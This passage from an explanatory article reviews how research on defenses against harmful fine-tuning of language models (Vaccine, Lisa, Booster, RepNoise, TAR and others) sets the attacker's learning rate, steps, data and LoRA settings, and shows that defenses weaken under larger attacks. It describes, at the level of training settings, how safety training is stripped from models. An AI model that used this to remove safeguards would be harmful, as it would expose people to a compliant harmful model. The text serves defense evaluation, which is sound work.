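# Attacker optimization budgets in harmful fine-tuning defense evaluations

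## What makes up an attacker's optimization budget?

Harmful fine-tuning further trains a safety-trained language model on harmful requests paired with answers that fulfil them, so that the model complies with requests it was trained to refuse. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), an early attempt to set rules for research on the problem, reviews the first attacks, from late 2023. One removed GPT-4's safeguards through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service with as few as 15 harmful examples. Another cut the refusal rates of several Llama 2 models to near zero for less than $200 of training.

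Researchers have since proposed dozens of defenses. To test one, they typically apply it to a model, fine-tune that model on harmful data, and count how often it then gives harmful answers. The count depends on both the defense and the attack's optimization budget, meaning how hard the researchers train the model during the attack. This budget covers the learning rate, the number of training steps, the batch size, the amount of harmful data, and which weights the attack may change.

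### Who sets the budget

Much of the research assumes a fine-tuning service, where a customer uploads a file of examples and a provider such as OpenAI trains its own model on the file and hosts the result. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the customer controls only the data, while the provider picks the training algorithm and all its settings. The customer's file mixes harmful examples with ordinary ones for some legitimate task, and the harmful share is called the poison ratio, written p. The customer need not be malicious, since they may collect harmful examples without noticing. *Antibody* (2026), a defense, keeps the same assumptions.

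An attacker may instead hold the weights, because the developer published them or somebody stole them. Access controls cannot apply to weights that anyone can download, and users can remove safeguards by modifying the weights directly (*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, 2025). In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) describe such an attacker as controlling the data, the training objective, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the number of updates. The defender acts once, before release, and the attacker picks a budget afterwards. Nobody can keep that budget small, as a provider can for all its customers.

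The setting also limits which defenses are available. A developer applies an alignment-stage defense before anyone else fine-tunes the model. Vaccine, for instance, trains a model to keep refusing while an adversarial disturbance shifts its internal activations, and Booster penalizes the drop in the model's error on harmful answers after one simulated harmful training step. Both can protect a model that its developer gives away. A fine-tuning-stage defense such as Lisa changes the fine-tuning run, so the defender must control that run, and an attacker who holds the weights can leave the defense out.

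### How a test scores a defense

Papers measure harmfulness on scales that are not interchangeable. The papers on Vaccine and Booster use a harmful score, which is the percentage of answers to held-out harmful prompts that a moderation model flags as unsafe. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) computes it on 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and answers that crowdworkers labelled safe or unsafe. Researchers more often ask GPT-4 to rate the answers, according to the survey by Huang and colleagues. Some papers report an attack success rate, the percentage of harmful prompts that a judge model classifies as fully answered, or a StrongREJECT score, which rates from 0 to 1 how useful an answer is for the harmful request.

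A defended model's harmful score needs to be compared with that of an undefended reference, which is the same model under the same attack without the defense. Several papers call their reference SFT, after supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary method of training on example answers. In the default Booster test, the undefended reference ends at 33.7% and the defended model at 8.3%, so the defense lowers the harmful score by 25.4 percentage points.

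The undefended reference has to come from the same experiment, because undefended models in different papers can differ widely in safety before any harmful data is added. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) also attacks a Llama2-7B model with 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, yet its undefended model reaches a harmful score of 55.2%. Harmful data cannot account for the difference from *Booster*, since after fine-tuning on clean data alone, the undefended model already scored 48.6% in the *Vaccine* experiments, compared with 1.3% in the *Booster* experiments.

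The remaining measurement is usefulness. Under the fine-tuning service, this is usually accuracy on the customer's own task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. For open weights, it is general capability, measured with standard question sets. Zloczower and colleagues stress that the attacker needs a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable. A model that complies but writes incoherently is of no use to the attacker. A defense can therefore succeed either by preserving refusals or by making the attack wreck the model, and evaluators cannot distinguish these outcomes from the harmful score alone.

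*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) states the defender's problem formally. The defender looks for weights θ that

minimize ASR(A(θ, D_attack), D_test), subject to usefulness ≥ u.

Here ASR is the attack success rate, D_attack is the attacker's data, D_test is a set of harmful prompts that the attack did not train on, and u is the lowest acceptable usefulness of the defended model. A(θ, D_attack) denotes the weights after the attack. A is a whole training run, so its result depends on every setting of that run, although the notation shows only the starting weights and the data.

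### The parts of the budget

A training step is one update of the weights, computed from one batch of examples. In its plainest form the update is

w_{t+1} = w_t − η g(w_t),

where w_t is the set of weights after t steps and g is the gradient, the direction in which the model's error on the batch grows fastest. Subtracting the gradient moves the model toward producing the answers in the batch. The learning rate η scales the size of the move. Over a whole run, the total displacement of the weights is the sum of all these moves, so an attack can travel farther from the released model either by taking larger steps or by taking more of them.

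Batch size is the number of examples used in each training step, and an epoch is one pass through the training data. Both matter even when the data are harmless. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports an experiment that fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset. Before fine-tuning, a GPT-4 judge rated 0.3% of the model's answers to harmful prompts as highly harmful. At a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵, this rose to 16.1% with a batch size of 128 and 23.6% with a batch size of 16. At 5×10⁻⁵, it rose to 34.2% and 46.4%, respectively. Training with a batch size of 16 takes eight times as many steps over the same data as training with a batch size of 128.

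The amount of harmful data can be described as a ratio or a count, and papers often vary one while the other changes with it. At a 10% poison ratio, a dataset of 500 examples contains 50 harmful ones, and a dataset of 2,500 contains 250. In the Booster experiments, the undefended reference scores 13.6% after the smaller of these attacks and 75.3% after the larger. The larger attack also runs for five times as many steps, so the increase can't be attributed to the harmful examples alone. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) separates ratio from count more cleanly. In its experiments fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mixtures of clean and poisoned examples, changing the amount of clean data had minimal effect on the attack's success. The number of poisoned examples mattered, and lower learning rates required more of them. The study concerns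 data poisoning, a related attack that plants a chosen behavior in a model, so its result is only suggestive for harmful fine-tuning.

The optimizer is the rule that turns a gradient into an update. Most of the experiments here use Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so the learning rate roughly sets how far a weight moves per step.

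A schedule changes the learning rate during the run. In the attack that Zloczower and colleagues use, which is typical, the rate rises for the first 337 of 3,375 steps (warmup) and then falls along a cosine curve. If the curve ends at zero, the average rate over the run is about half the peak. A run reported with "a learning rate of 10⁻⁴" under such a schedule therefore has about half the summed step size of a run of the same length at a constant 10⁻⁴.

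An attack can train all of a model's weights or only a small addition to them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains pairs of thin matrices, whose product is added to the model's existing weight matrices. One attention matrix in Llama2-7B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, the setting in the Booster experiments, LoRA trains 32 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 262,144 numbers for that matrix, or 1.6% of the total. Full-parameter fine-tuning can change all 16.8 million. LoRA is popular because it saves memory and time, but it also limits the attack to a narrow set of changes.

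### Counting steps and counting exposure

Three of these quantities fix the length of a run:

steps = epochs × examples / batch size.

The default attack on Booster trains the model on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, for 20 epochs with a batch size of 10. That makes 20 × 1,000 / 10 = 2,000 steps. The model trains on each of the 100 distinct harmful examples 20 times, for a total of 2,000 harmful presentations, or an average of one per batch.

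Now halve the batch size to 5, as in the default attack on Vaccine. The run doubles to 4,000 steps. The harmful exposure stays where it was, with the same 100 examples and the same 2,000 presentations, because batch size does not enter into

harmful presentations = epochs × examples × p.

The attack gets twice as many updates out of the same material, and half as much harmful material in each update.

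An attack with fewer steps can also expose the model to more harmful data. Zloczower and colleagues train on 9,000 harmful pairs only, for three epochs at a batch size of eight. The formula gives 3,375 steps, fewer than the 4,000 of the Vaccine attack. Yet their attack presents harmful examples 27,000 times, more than thirteen times as often as the Vaccine attack, and uses 90 times as many distinct harmful examples.

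A step count alone does not describe an attack. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) attacked an undefended Llama-2-7B-chat by fine-tuning it on purely harmful data, then scored its answers with a classifier from 0 (harmless) to 1. The model reached 0.74 both with 1,000 examples at a learning rate of 8×10⁻⁵ and with 10,000 examples at 3×10⁻⁵. With one epoch and a batch size of eight, the first run takes 125 steps and the second 1,250.

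More training steps do not guarantee more harm. In the Alpaca experiment, training for five times as many steps (five epochs instead of one) lowered the share of highly harmful answers from 16.1% to 13.0%. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) selects the harmless examples that most damage safety, and finds that harmfulness peaks at around 50 to 100 selected examples and at batch sizes between 10 and 20, then declines. These results come from benign data, where extra training does not push the model directly toward harmful answers, but they still give reason not to assume that the largest value of each setting makes the strongest attack.

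### When the attack is too weak to test anything

Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-chat at different learning rates, with and without their defense, RepNoise. RepNoise trains the model's internal representations of harmful text to resemble random noise. Higher scores mean more harmful answers.

| Learning rate | Undefended reference | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|
| 1×10⁻⁵ | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 2×10⁻⁵ | 0.14 | 0.16 |
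| 4×10⁻⁵ | 0.72 | 0.00 (disfluent) |
| 5×10⁻⁵ | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| 1×10⁻⁴ | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| 5×10⁻⁴ | 0.00 (disfluent) | 0.00 (disfluent) |

At a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵, the defended model looks excellent, but so does the undefended model, so a method that does nothing would also pass this test. The attack first breaks the undefended model at 4×10⁻⁵, and the experiment cannot distinguish a defense from no defense below that rate. At 5×10⁻⁴, both models score a perfect 0.00 because neither writes fluent text any more. The attack fails there because it destroys the fluency the attacker also needs, not because of the defense.

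It is easy to evaluate a defense against a weak attack by accident. When the same team repeated a published attack with 100 harmful examples, the harmfulness of their undefended model rose only from 0.04 to 0.06, so they built stronger attacks. No single learning rate counts as too low in every setup. The rate of 1×10⁻⁵ that barely moved Llama-2-7B-chat in the table is also the rate in the default Booster attack, where the undefended reference reached 33.7% over 20 epochs. The models and scoring differ, so the two results are not exactly comparable, but a rate that has no effect in a short run may have a substantial effect in a long one. The effect also depends on the model. *DataRx* (2026) finds that Mistral, the model with the weakest initial safety in its comparison, degrades substantially even at 2×10⁻⁵. It suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated the risk of fine-tuning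 on ordinary tasks because they combined safer models with conservative learning rates.

A claim that a safeguard is durable, meaning that it still works after an attacker has fine-tuned the model, is a claim about the attacker's budget. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* includes this budget in its definitions. The defender sets a threshold of acceptable harmfulness. Under strong resistance, the model stays below the threshold however many steps the attacker takes. Under weak resistance, crossing the threshold takes more steps than the attacker's budget allows. To measure either, the paper recommends large datasets, many epochs and a sweep of the learning rate, which means running the attack at many settings and keeping the most damaging one. The sweep should start at a rate too low for the model to learn anything and end at one high enough to ruin it. A defense has to be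 tested against the attack between those extremes that leaves the undefended model both harmful and capable.

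## What attack settings do Vaccine, Lisa, Booster and later defenses use?

One group at the Georgia Institute of Technology published Vaccine, Lisa and Booster in 2024. All three assume a fine-tuning service whose provider has safety examples (harmful prompts paired with safe answers) but cannot separate the harmful examples in a customer's file from the rest.

Vaccine is based on the observation that harmful fine-tuning makes a model's internal activations on the safety examples drift. Huang and colleagues think this drift is probably why refusals disappear. Vaccine imitates it during alignment by adding, at each step, the small disturbance that most increases the model's error on safe answers.

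Booster needs harmful answers as well as safe ones because it simulates a harmful training step at every step of alignment. Its penalty favors weights from which the simulated step lowers the loss on harmful answers by less.

*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) changes the customer's fine-tuning run and leaves alignment as it is. The run alternates between 100 steps on safety examples and 900 steps on the customer's file. A penalty keeps the weights close to where the previous block of steps left them.

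### The default attacks

Vaccine, Lisa and Booster simulate the attack in the same way. They first align a pretrained model, usually Llama2-7B, on safety examples, then fine-tune it on a mix of harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails and examples of an ordinary task. That task is usually SST2 (classifying film reviews as positive or negative), but some experiments use AGNEWS (sorting news articles by topic), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) or AlpacaEval (general instructions).

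| Setting | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1×10⁻⁵ | 1×10⁻⁵ | 1×10⁻⁵ |
| Epochs | 20 (50 for GSM8K) | 20 (50 for GSM8K) | 20 (100 for AlpacaEval) |
| Batch size | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Examples | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Poison ratio | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful presentations | 2,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| LoRA rank | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| LoRA alpha | not stated | not stated | 4 |
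| Steps | 4,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |

The learning rate and poison ratio are the same throughout, but the Lisa attack runs for ten times as many steps as the Booster attack. Lisa uses one step in ten to train on safety examples. If the 20,000 steps include these, only 18,000 train on the customer's file. A fine-tuning-stage defense can therefore use up part of the attacker's budget, which an alignment-stage defense cannot do.

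The ordinary task also changes the number of attack steps. For GSM8K, the main text of *Vaccine* gives 5,000 examples and its appendix gives 4,000, so the attack takes either 50,000 or 40,000 steps. *Lisa*'s GSM8K attack takes 50,000 steps. *Booster*'s takes 2,000, because it kept 20 epochs and 1,000 examples for that task. For AlpacaEval, *Booster* used 700 examples for 100 epochs, or 7,000 steps. Two papers can therefore both report a GSM8K result at a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵ and a poison ratio of 10%, even though one attack took 25 times as many steps as the other.

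LoRA multiplies the product of its two thin matrices by a scaling factor, alpha, divided by the rank, then adds the result to the original weights. In the Booster attack, this multiplier is 4/32, or 0.125. Readers cannot calculate it for the other two attacks from the papers alone, so they cannot assume that equal learning rates produce equally large changes in the model.

*Vaccine* states a default harmful ratio of 10%, but some of its "default" results match those for 5%. In its experiments at 10%, the undefended model has a harmful score of 55.2% and the defended model 48.2%. Its comparisons of models and tasks "under default setting" instead give 52.8% and 42.8%, the same scores as its experiment with 5% harmful data. The defense lowers the score by 10.0 points at 5% and by 7.0 points at 10%. *Booster* contains a similar discrepancy. Its main comparison of tasks gives the undefended model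 a score of 14.8% on GSM8K, but an appendix lists that score for a ratio of 5% and gives 23.2% for 10%.

All three papers also test settings beyond their defaults, mainly by changing the data. *Vaccine* and *Booster* test poison ratios from 0 to 20% and datasets of 500 to 2,500 examples. *Lisa* tests ratios up to 30%, or 100% in an appendix, and datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples. The learning rate stays at 1×10⁻⁵ in all of these tests.

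### Where the learning rate comes from

Only the *Vaccine* paper gives a reason for the learning rate. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues report that a larger rate strengthened the harmful effect of fine-tuning but did not improve accuracy on the customer's task, so they chose the smaller one. *Booster* adopts the same value, citing *Vaccine*. *Lisa* calls the rate "small" and does not discuss it.

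In Vaccine's tests, a larger learning rate increased harm and left task performance unchanged. This is a sensible reason for a provider that sets the rate for all its customers to avoid a larger one, but it gives an attacker who controls the rate a reason to use it. The paper therefore identifies a stronger attack than its default. Its appendix gives neither the larger rates nor the scores they produced, so it does not show how Vaccine performs against them.

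The customer's task also determined the length of the run. Huang and colleagues trained for 50 epochs on GSM8K because that task needs longer to reach a training error near zero. A higher learning rate, which they didn't use, might also have worked. SST2 hardly needs either change, because its answers are single words and the undefended model reaches an accuracy of about 94% at the low rate.

Two further settings have practical explanations. The group used LoRA because it had limited computing resources. It regarded high poison ratios as less common because a provider's ordinary screening would more easily catch a file full of harmful examples. Neither explanation concerns what a determined attacker would do, and the second doesn't apply to an attacker who holds the weights and can fine-tune the model without going through a provider.

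The default Booster attack may also end early. Huang and colleagues plotted the harmful score during the run and observed that the undefended model's score still seemed to be rising after 2,000 steps. The reported 33.7%, measured when the run stopped, is therefore probably not the highest score this attack can reach at the same learning rate.

### The defender trains harder than the attacker

The same papers use much larger learning rates for alignment than for the attack. Vaccine aligns its model at 1×10⁻³ and then attacks it at 1×10⁻⁵, and Lisa's experiments use the same two values. Booster aligns at 5×10⁻⁴, 50 times its attack learning rate.

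Huang and colleagues chose Vaccine's alignment settings so that the training error on safety examples would end close to zero, at around 0.01. They found that training easily got stuck at a high error with a smaller learning rate or a larger batch, and that this problem was worse with Vaccine than with ordinary alignment. This gave them good reason to use a high learning rate for alignment. However, they tuned the alignment run until the model had learned the safe answers, while they tuned the attack to what the customer's task required.

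The number of steps widens the gap. Vaccine's alignment covers 2,000 safety examples for 50 epochs at a batch size of 5, which makes 20,000 steps. With an Adam-type optimizer, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps gives a rough ceiling on how far a weight can travel:

- alignment: 20,000 × 10⁻³ = 20
- attack: 4,000 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.04

The defender's ceiling is 500 times the attacker's. Both runs use warmup and cosine decay, so the type of schedule does not affect the comparison. For Booster, alignment takes 10,000 steps, and the products are 5 for the defender and 0.02 for the attacker, a ratio of 250.

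These ratios overstate the difference in how far the weights actually move, because successive updates partly cancel out. An attack may also need to move the weights much less than alignment did. The default Booster attack substantially damages the undefended model with a small fraction of the defender's training, so a large gap in learning rates does not by itself make an attack too weak to test a defense.

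Within each paper, the defender and the attacker train adapters of the same rank on the same model with the same optimizer, and the defender's alignment runs succeed at 50 to 100 times the attacker's learning rate. The attacker's low rate therefore can't be justified on the grounds that LoRA training on these models fails at higher rates. The alignment runs don't show whether an attack at such a rate would leave the model coherent and capable, which can only be tested by running the attack.

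### How far the recipe spread

*Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces T-Vaccine, which applies Vaccine's disturbance only to selected layers, favoring those where harmful data produce the largest gradients. This saves enough memory to align a seven-billion-parameter model on a consumer graphics card. Tiansheng Huang, the first author of the *Vaccine*, *Lisa* and *Booster* papers, is also an author of this one. The attack on T-Vaccine uses Vaccine's LoRA rank and Booster's alpha and batch size. Its learning rate is again 1×10⁻⁵, compared with 1×10⁻³ for alignment.

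*CTRAP* (2025) prepares a model so that harmful training makes it collapse into repeating a single meaningless word, while ordinary fine-tuning leaves it intact. The test attack uses the same rank, alpha, number of epochs and batch size as *Booster*, and the paper cites *Vaccine* and *Booster* for its learning rate. The fine-tuning dataset is half the size, at 500 examples.

*Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (VAA, 2025) identifies the safety examples that a model forgets most easily during fine-tuning and adjusts alignment so that the model learns them as thoroughly as the others. Its test attack differs from the usual one by updating all of the model's weights and tripling the learning rate.

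| Attack setting | T-Vaccine | CTRAP | VAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | LoRA, rank 8, alpha 4 | LoRA, rank 32, alpha 4 | all |
| Learning rate | 1×10⁻⁵ | 1×10⁻⁵ | 3×10⁻⁵ |
| Epochs | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Batch size | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Examples | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Poison ratio | 10% | 5–25% | 10% |
| Steps | 2,000 | 1,000 | 625 |
| Learning rate in alignment | 1×10⁻³ | 5×10⁻⁴ | 1×10⁻⁴ |

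CTRAP's test uses half as many fine-tuning examples as *Booster*'s, which made a considerable difference to the results. With 10% harmful data, the undefended Gemma2-9B model reaches a harmful score of 9.4% in CTRAP's test, compared with 64.3% in the *Booster* experiments, which used 1,000 examples and the same learning rate, rank, alpha, batch size and number of epochs. The number of examples may not explain the whole difference, since CTRAP's alignment data also include 5,000 ordinary helpful conversations. An undefended score of 9.4% leaves a defense little to prevent, and with 5% harmful data the undefended score is only 4.7%.

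*CTRAP* also includes a harsher test, with files of 100 to 500 examples that are all harmful. At 20 epochs and a batch size of 10, these attacks take 200 to 1,000 steps. The longest attack shows the model harmful examples 10,000 times, as many as the default Lisa attack, but in a twentieth of the steps. The learning rate remains 1×10⁻⁵.

The VAA attack is harder to classify because *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* gives conflicting reasons for its settings. The paper says it trains every weight to simulate the worst case, since changing all parameters may amplify harmful behavior. It also says it sets the attack's learning rate below that of alignment because fine-tuning is the more sensitive stage. If so, a higher rate could do more damage, and a worst-case test would have to include it. Still, the attack's rate is about a third of the alignment rate, a much narrower gap than in the earlier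 papers.

VAA's attack is also short. It runs for 625 steps and presents harmful examples 500 times, a quarter as often as the default Booster attack. The undefended reference ends at 32.9%, close to Booster's 33.7%. But VAA's reference already scores 23.1% after fine-tuning on clean data, so the harmful examples add about 10 points, compared with about 32 in the *Booster* experiments. The models and alignment data also differ, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of full-parameter training. It does show that an attack can be stronger than the recipe in two settings, weaker in two others, and end at nearly the same score.

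*SDD* (2025) assumes an attacker who holds the weights and so sets the whole budget. The defense teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that an attacker who trains against these answers should also damage the model's general ability. Its main tests use 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples and no ordinary ones. A further experiment uses larger sets, but the main comparison with other defenses stops at 100 examples, a limit the assumed attacker does not face.

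Those small files can still do more damage than the recipe does. *SDD* applied Booster to Llama2-7B and found that the share of answers with the highest harm rating rose from 0% to 66.7% after fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples. In the same test, the undefended model's share rose from 26.7% to 56.7%. In Booster's own default test, the defended model had a harmful score of 8.3% after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples mixed with 900 ordinary ones. The two tests used different data and scoring, so the 66.7% and 8.3% are not directly comparable, but a reader clearly cannot judge which attack was harder from the number of harmful examples.

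### RepNoise and TAR

Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise, their 2024 alignment-stage defense, by attacking models with up to 10,000 harmful pairs and no ordinary task. They trained for one epoch and repeated the attack at several learning rates, including 3×10⁻⁵ and 8×10⁻⁵. The largest of these attacks presents harmful examples 10,000 times, as does the default Lisa attack. It uses 10,000 distinct examples once each over 1,250 steps, while Lisa's attack uses 500 distinct examples 20 times each over 20,000 steps and at a lower learning rate.

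A defense that survives the RepNoise attacks may not survive the default Booster attack, even though the latter seems gentler. In tests by Rosati and colleagues at a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁵, the model with RepNoise stayed at about 0.1 on their harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, while the undefended model rose to about 0.7. Under the default attack in the Booster comparison by Huang and colleagues, RepNoise reached a harmful score of 32.1%, only 1.6 points below the undefended reference. The Booster comparison differs in that it starts from a pretrained model that the researchers aligned themselves, mixes the harmful examples with film reviews, and repeats them for 20 epochs. It is unclear which of these differences matters, but attacks evidently cannot be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong.

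TAR, a defense for open-weight models by Tamirisa and colleagues, comes closest to accounting for a range of possible attacks. During training, it simulates several consecutive attack steps, where Booster simulates one. Tamirisa and colleagues then tested models against up to 28 attacks, including full-parameter ones. Testing this many attacks can show which settings break the defense, rather than only whether a single default setting does.

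Later comparisons tend to test a narrower range of attacks. Liu and colleagues included TAR among their baselines and attacked it with settings inherited from earlier work. With the default 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, TAR ended at a harmful score of 19.2% and T-Vaccine at 15.0%. They also varied the poison ratio, task and model, but kept the learning rate at 1×10⁻⁵. T-Vaccine's lead over TAR was therefore shown only for attacks at that rate, although TAR was designed to withstand a much wider range of attacks.

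## Do the defenses' own results weaken as the attack grows?

The tests of Vaccine, Lisa and Booster all fix the attacker's learning rate at 1×10⁻⁵ but vary the number of fine-tuning examples. The number of epochs is also fixed, so more examples mean a longer training run. The papers' tables therefore show how each defense performs as part of the attacker's budget grows.

### The gain rises, peaks and falls

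The clearest case comes from Huang and colleagues, who compared Booster with earlier defenses on film reviews mixed with 10% harmful data and increased the dataset from 500 to 2,500 examples. The table gives harmful scores in percent, with each defense's gain over the undefended reference in brackets.

| Examples | Steps | Undefended | RepNoise | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
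| 500 | 1,000 | 13.6 | 13.3 (0.3) | 4.5 (9.1) | 10.6 (3.0) | 3.8 (9.8) |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 33.7 | 32.1 (1.6) | 28.3 (5.4) | 23.7 (10.0) | 8.3 (25.4) |
| 1,500 | 3,000 | 63.9 | 58.2 (5.7) | 53.6 (10.3) | 33.5 (30.4) | 20.1 (43.8) |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 74.0 | 68.6 (5.4) | 66.7 (7.3) | 46.7 (27.3) | 33.6 (40.4) |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 75.3 | 73.1 (2.2) | 73.8 (1.5) | 51.5 (23.8) | 50.9 (24.4) |

Booster's gain peaks at 43.8 points with 1,500 examples and falls to 24.4 with 2,500. Small attacks leave the undefended model fairly safe, which limits the gain any defense can show. With 500 examples, even a perfect defense would gain only 13.6 points. In the largest attacks, the undefended model's score levels off near 75% while the defended model keeps getting worse. Between 2,000 and 2,500 examples, the undefended score rises by 1.3 points and Booster's by 17.3. The experiment stops at 2,500 examples,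 so it does not show whether Booster would also reach 75% in a larger attack.

The reported gain therefore depends on where on this curve the experimenters stop. The default attack uses 1,000 examples, at which point the undefended model's score is still rising and is less than half of its eventual value. Booster's gain is almost the same there (25.4 points) as with 2,500 examples, but the defended model gives harmful answers to 8.3% of prompts in the default attack and 50.9% with 2,500 examples. Huang and colleagues summarize the experiment by its average gain of 28.8 points, which doesn't show this difference. Booster's lead over Lisa also shrinks, from 15.4 points in the default attack to 0.6 in the largest.

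The same scores show how many more examples an attacker needs against each defense. The undefended model reaches 33.7% with 1,000 examples, and the model with Booster reaches 33.6% with 2,000. With 2,500 examples, the model with Booster reaches 50.9%, a score the undefended model would reach with about 1,300 if its score rises evenly between the tested sizes. Booster therefore roughly doubles the number of examples needed for a given level of harm on this task. By the same calculation, Vaccine adds only 13% to 22% for files of 1,000 to 2,000 examples. A doubling may matter to a provider that limits the size of its customers' files, but it matters little to an attacker who holds the weights, since Huang and colleagues report a fine-tuning time of about 0.1 hours, and doubling that adds about six minutes.

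Vaccine's final gain of 1.5 points may be due to chance, because with 1,000 test prompts, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of prompts alone. Training adds further variation. When Huang and colleagues set the size of Booster's simulated harmful step to zero, which makes it equivalent to ordinary alignment, the model scored 31.8% instead of the reference's 33.7%. Booster itself scores 8.3% in most of the default tests but 4.0% in another experiment that appears to use the same configuration. Booster's gains change by tens of points, so its overall pattern still holds, but differences of two or three points carry little information.

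A gain over the undefended model is also a lenient measure of success. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* discusses two thresholds for acceptable harmfulness after an attack. One is the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before the attack. The other only requires the defended model to be less harmful than the undefended one, and the paper does not count passing it as an actual defense. With 2,500 examples, Booster passes this second threshold by 24.4 points but still gives harmful answers to half of the test prompts.

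### Harmful examples and training steps rise together

A larger file brings both more harmful examples and more training steps, but a second Booster experiment helps separate their effects. Huang and colleagues kept the file at 1,000 examples and the run at 2,000 steps, and raised only the share of harmful data. Some of these attacks contain the same number of harmful examples as attacks in the sample-size experiment.

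| Harmful examples | Poison ratio | Steps | Undefended | Booster | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 1,000 | 13.6 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 5% | 2,000 | 21.9 | 4.8 | 17.1 |
| 150 | 15% | 2,000 | 49.3 | 14.2 | 35.1 |
| 150 | 10% | 3,000 | 63.9 | 20.1 | 43.8 |
| 200 | 20% | 2,000 | 61.7 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| 200 | 10% | 4,000 | 74.0 | 33.6 | 40.4 |

With the number of harmful examples held constant, the longer attack does more damage to both models in every comparison. Both attacks present each harmful example 20 times, and the longer one adds only film reviews. Huang and colleagues found that training on film reviews alone barely changes the harmful score, so the longer attack probably does more damage because it spreads the same harmful material over more updates. At 2,000 steps, doubling the number of harmful examples from 100 to 200 also raises the harmful score, from 33.7% to 61.7%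 for the undefended model and from 8.3% to 25.5% for Booster.

In all of these comparisons, the extra steps increase Booster's gain because the undefended model deteriorates faster. The gain falls only when the file grows beyond 1,500 examples. No experiment with a fixed number of harmful examples or a fixed number of steps covers the largest attack, so the tables do not show whether longer training alone would shrink the gain.

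The result also depends on how much safety data the defender uses. Huang and colleagues repeated the sample-size experiment after aligning the models on 500 safety examples instead of 5,000. Booster's harmful scores were then 12.2%, 26.6%, 47.5%, 67.3% and 71.8% as the number of fine-tuning examples increased. With 2,000 fine-tuning examples, the score is twice what it was after alignment on 5,000 safety examples, and with 2,500 it is close to the 75% at which the undefended model levelled off in the main experiment. This version has no undefended model for comparison, so how much Booster helped is unknown. Adding Vaccine to Booster lowers the final score only to 68.7%.

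### The longer runs in the Lisa experiments

The Lisa tests extend the range from 4,000 to 20,000 steps, again on film reviews with 10% harmful data. Huang and colleagues also tested Vaccine for comparison. Gains are again in brackets.

| Examples | Steps | Undefended | Vaccine | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 44.7 | 34.6 (10.1) | 34.8 (9.9) |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 51.0 | 47.1 (3.9) | 34.9 (16.1) |
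| 3,000 | 12,000 | 51.4 | 48.5 (2.9) | 35.4 (16.0) |
| 4,000 | 16,000 | 52.0 | 51.3 (0.7) | 37.1 (14.9) |
| 5,000 | 20,000 | 51.6 | 52.7 (−1.1) | 40.2 (11.4) |

Vaccine and Lisa look equally good at 4,000 steps, but at 20,000 steps Vaccine no longer helps, while Lisa still gives a gain of 11.4 points. Huang and colleagues introduce Lisa partly because Vaccine performs poorly when the customer's task needs more fine-tuning steps.

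Lisa holds up much better, partly because it keeps training on safety examples throughout the run. The undefended model scored 33.9% before any fine-tuning, so Lisa prevents nearly all of the attack's damage up to 3,000 examples. Beyond that, Lisa's score rises while the undefended model's stays flat, and at 5,000 examples the attack achieves about a third of its full effect. Lisa still gives some protection when all 5,000 examples are harmful, scoring 44.1% against 52.6% for the undefended model and 53.4% for Vaccine. Huang and colleagues conclude from this comparison that an alignment-stage defense is not sufficient on its own.

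Vaccine's gain declines less steeply in its own paper. *Vaccine* used 5% harmful data and increased the file from 500 to 2,500 examples, or from 2,000 to 10,000 steps. As the file grew, the gain was 8.2, 10.0, 6.0, 6.2 and 6.0 points. Vaccine therefore still had a gain at 10,000 steps, whereas in the Booster experiments it had lost its gain by 5,000 steps. The longest attack in the Booster experiments contained twice as many harmful examples and used a different adapter. When *Vaccine* instead raised the proportion of harmful data at a fixed 4,000 steps, the gain fell from 9.8 points at 5% to 3.4 at 20%.

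### Mathematics problems give a mixed answer

The longest attack on Vaccine uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and takes at least 40,000 steps, compared with 4,000 for film reviews. Vaccine lowers the harmful score on GSM8K by 3.4 points, from 68.4% to 65.0%, but by 10.0 points on film reviews in the same comparison. This looks like strong evidence that longer attacks weaken the defense.

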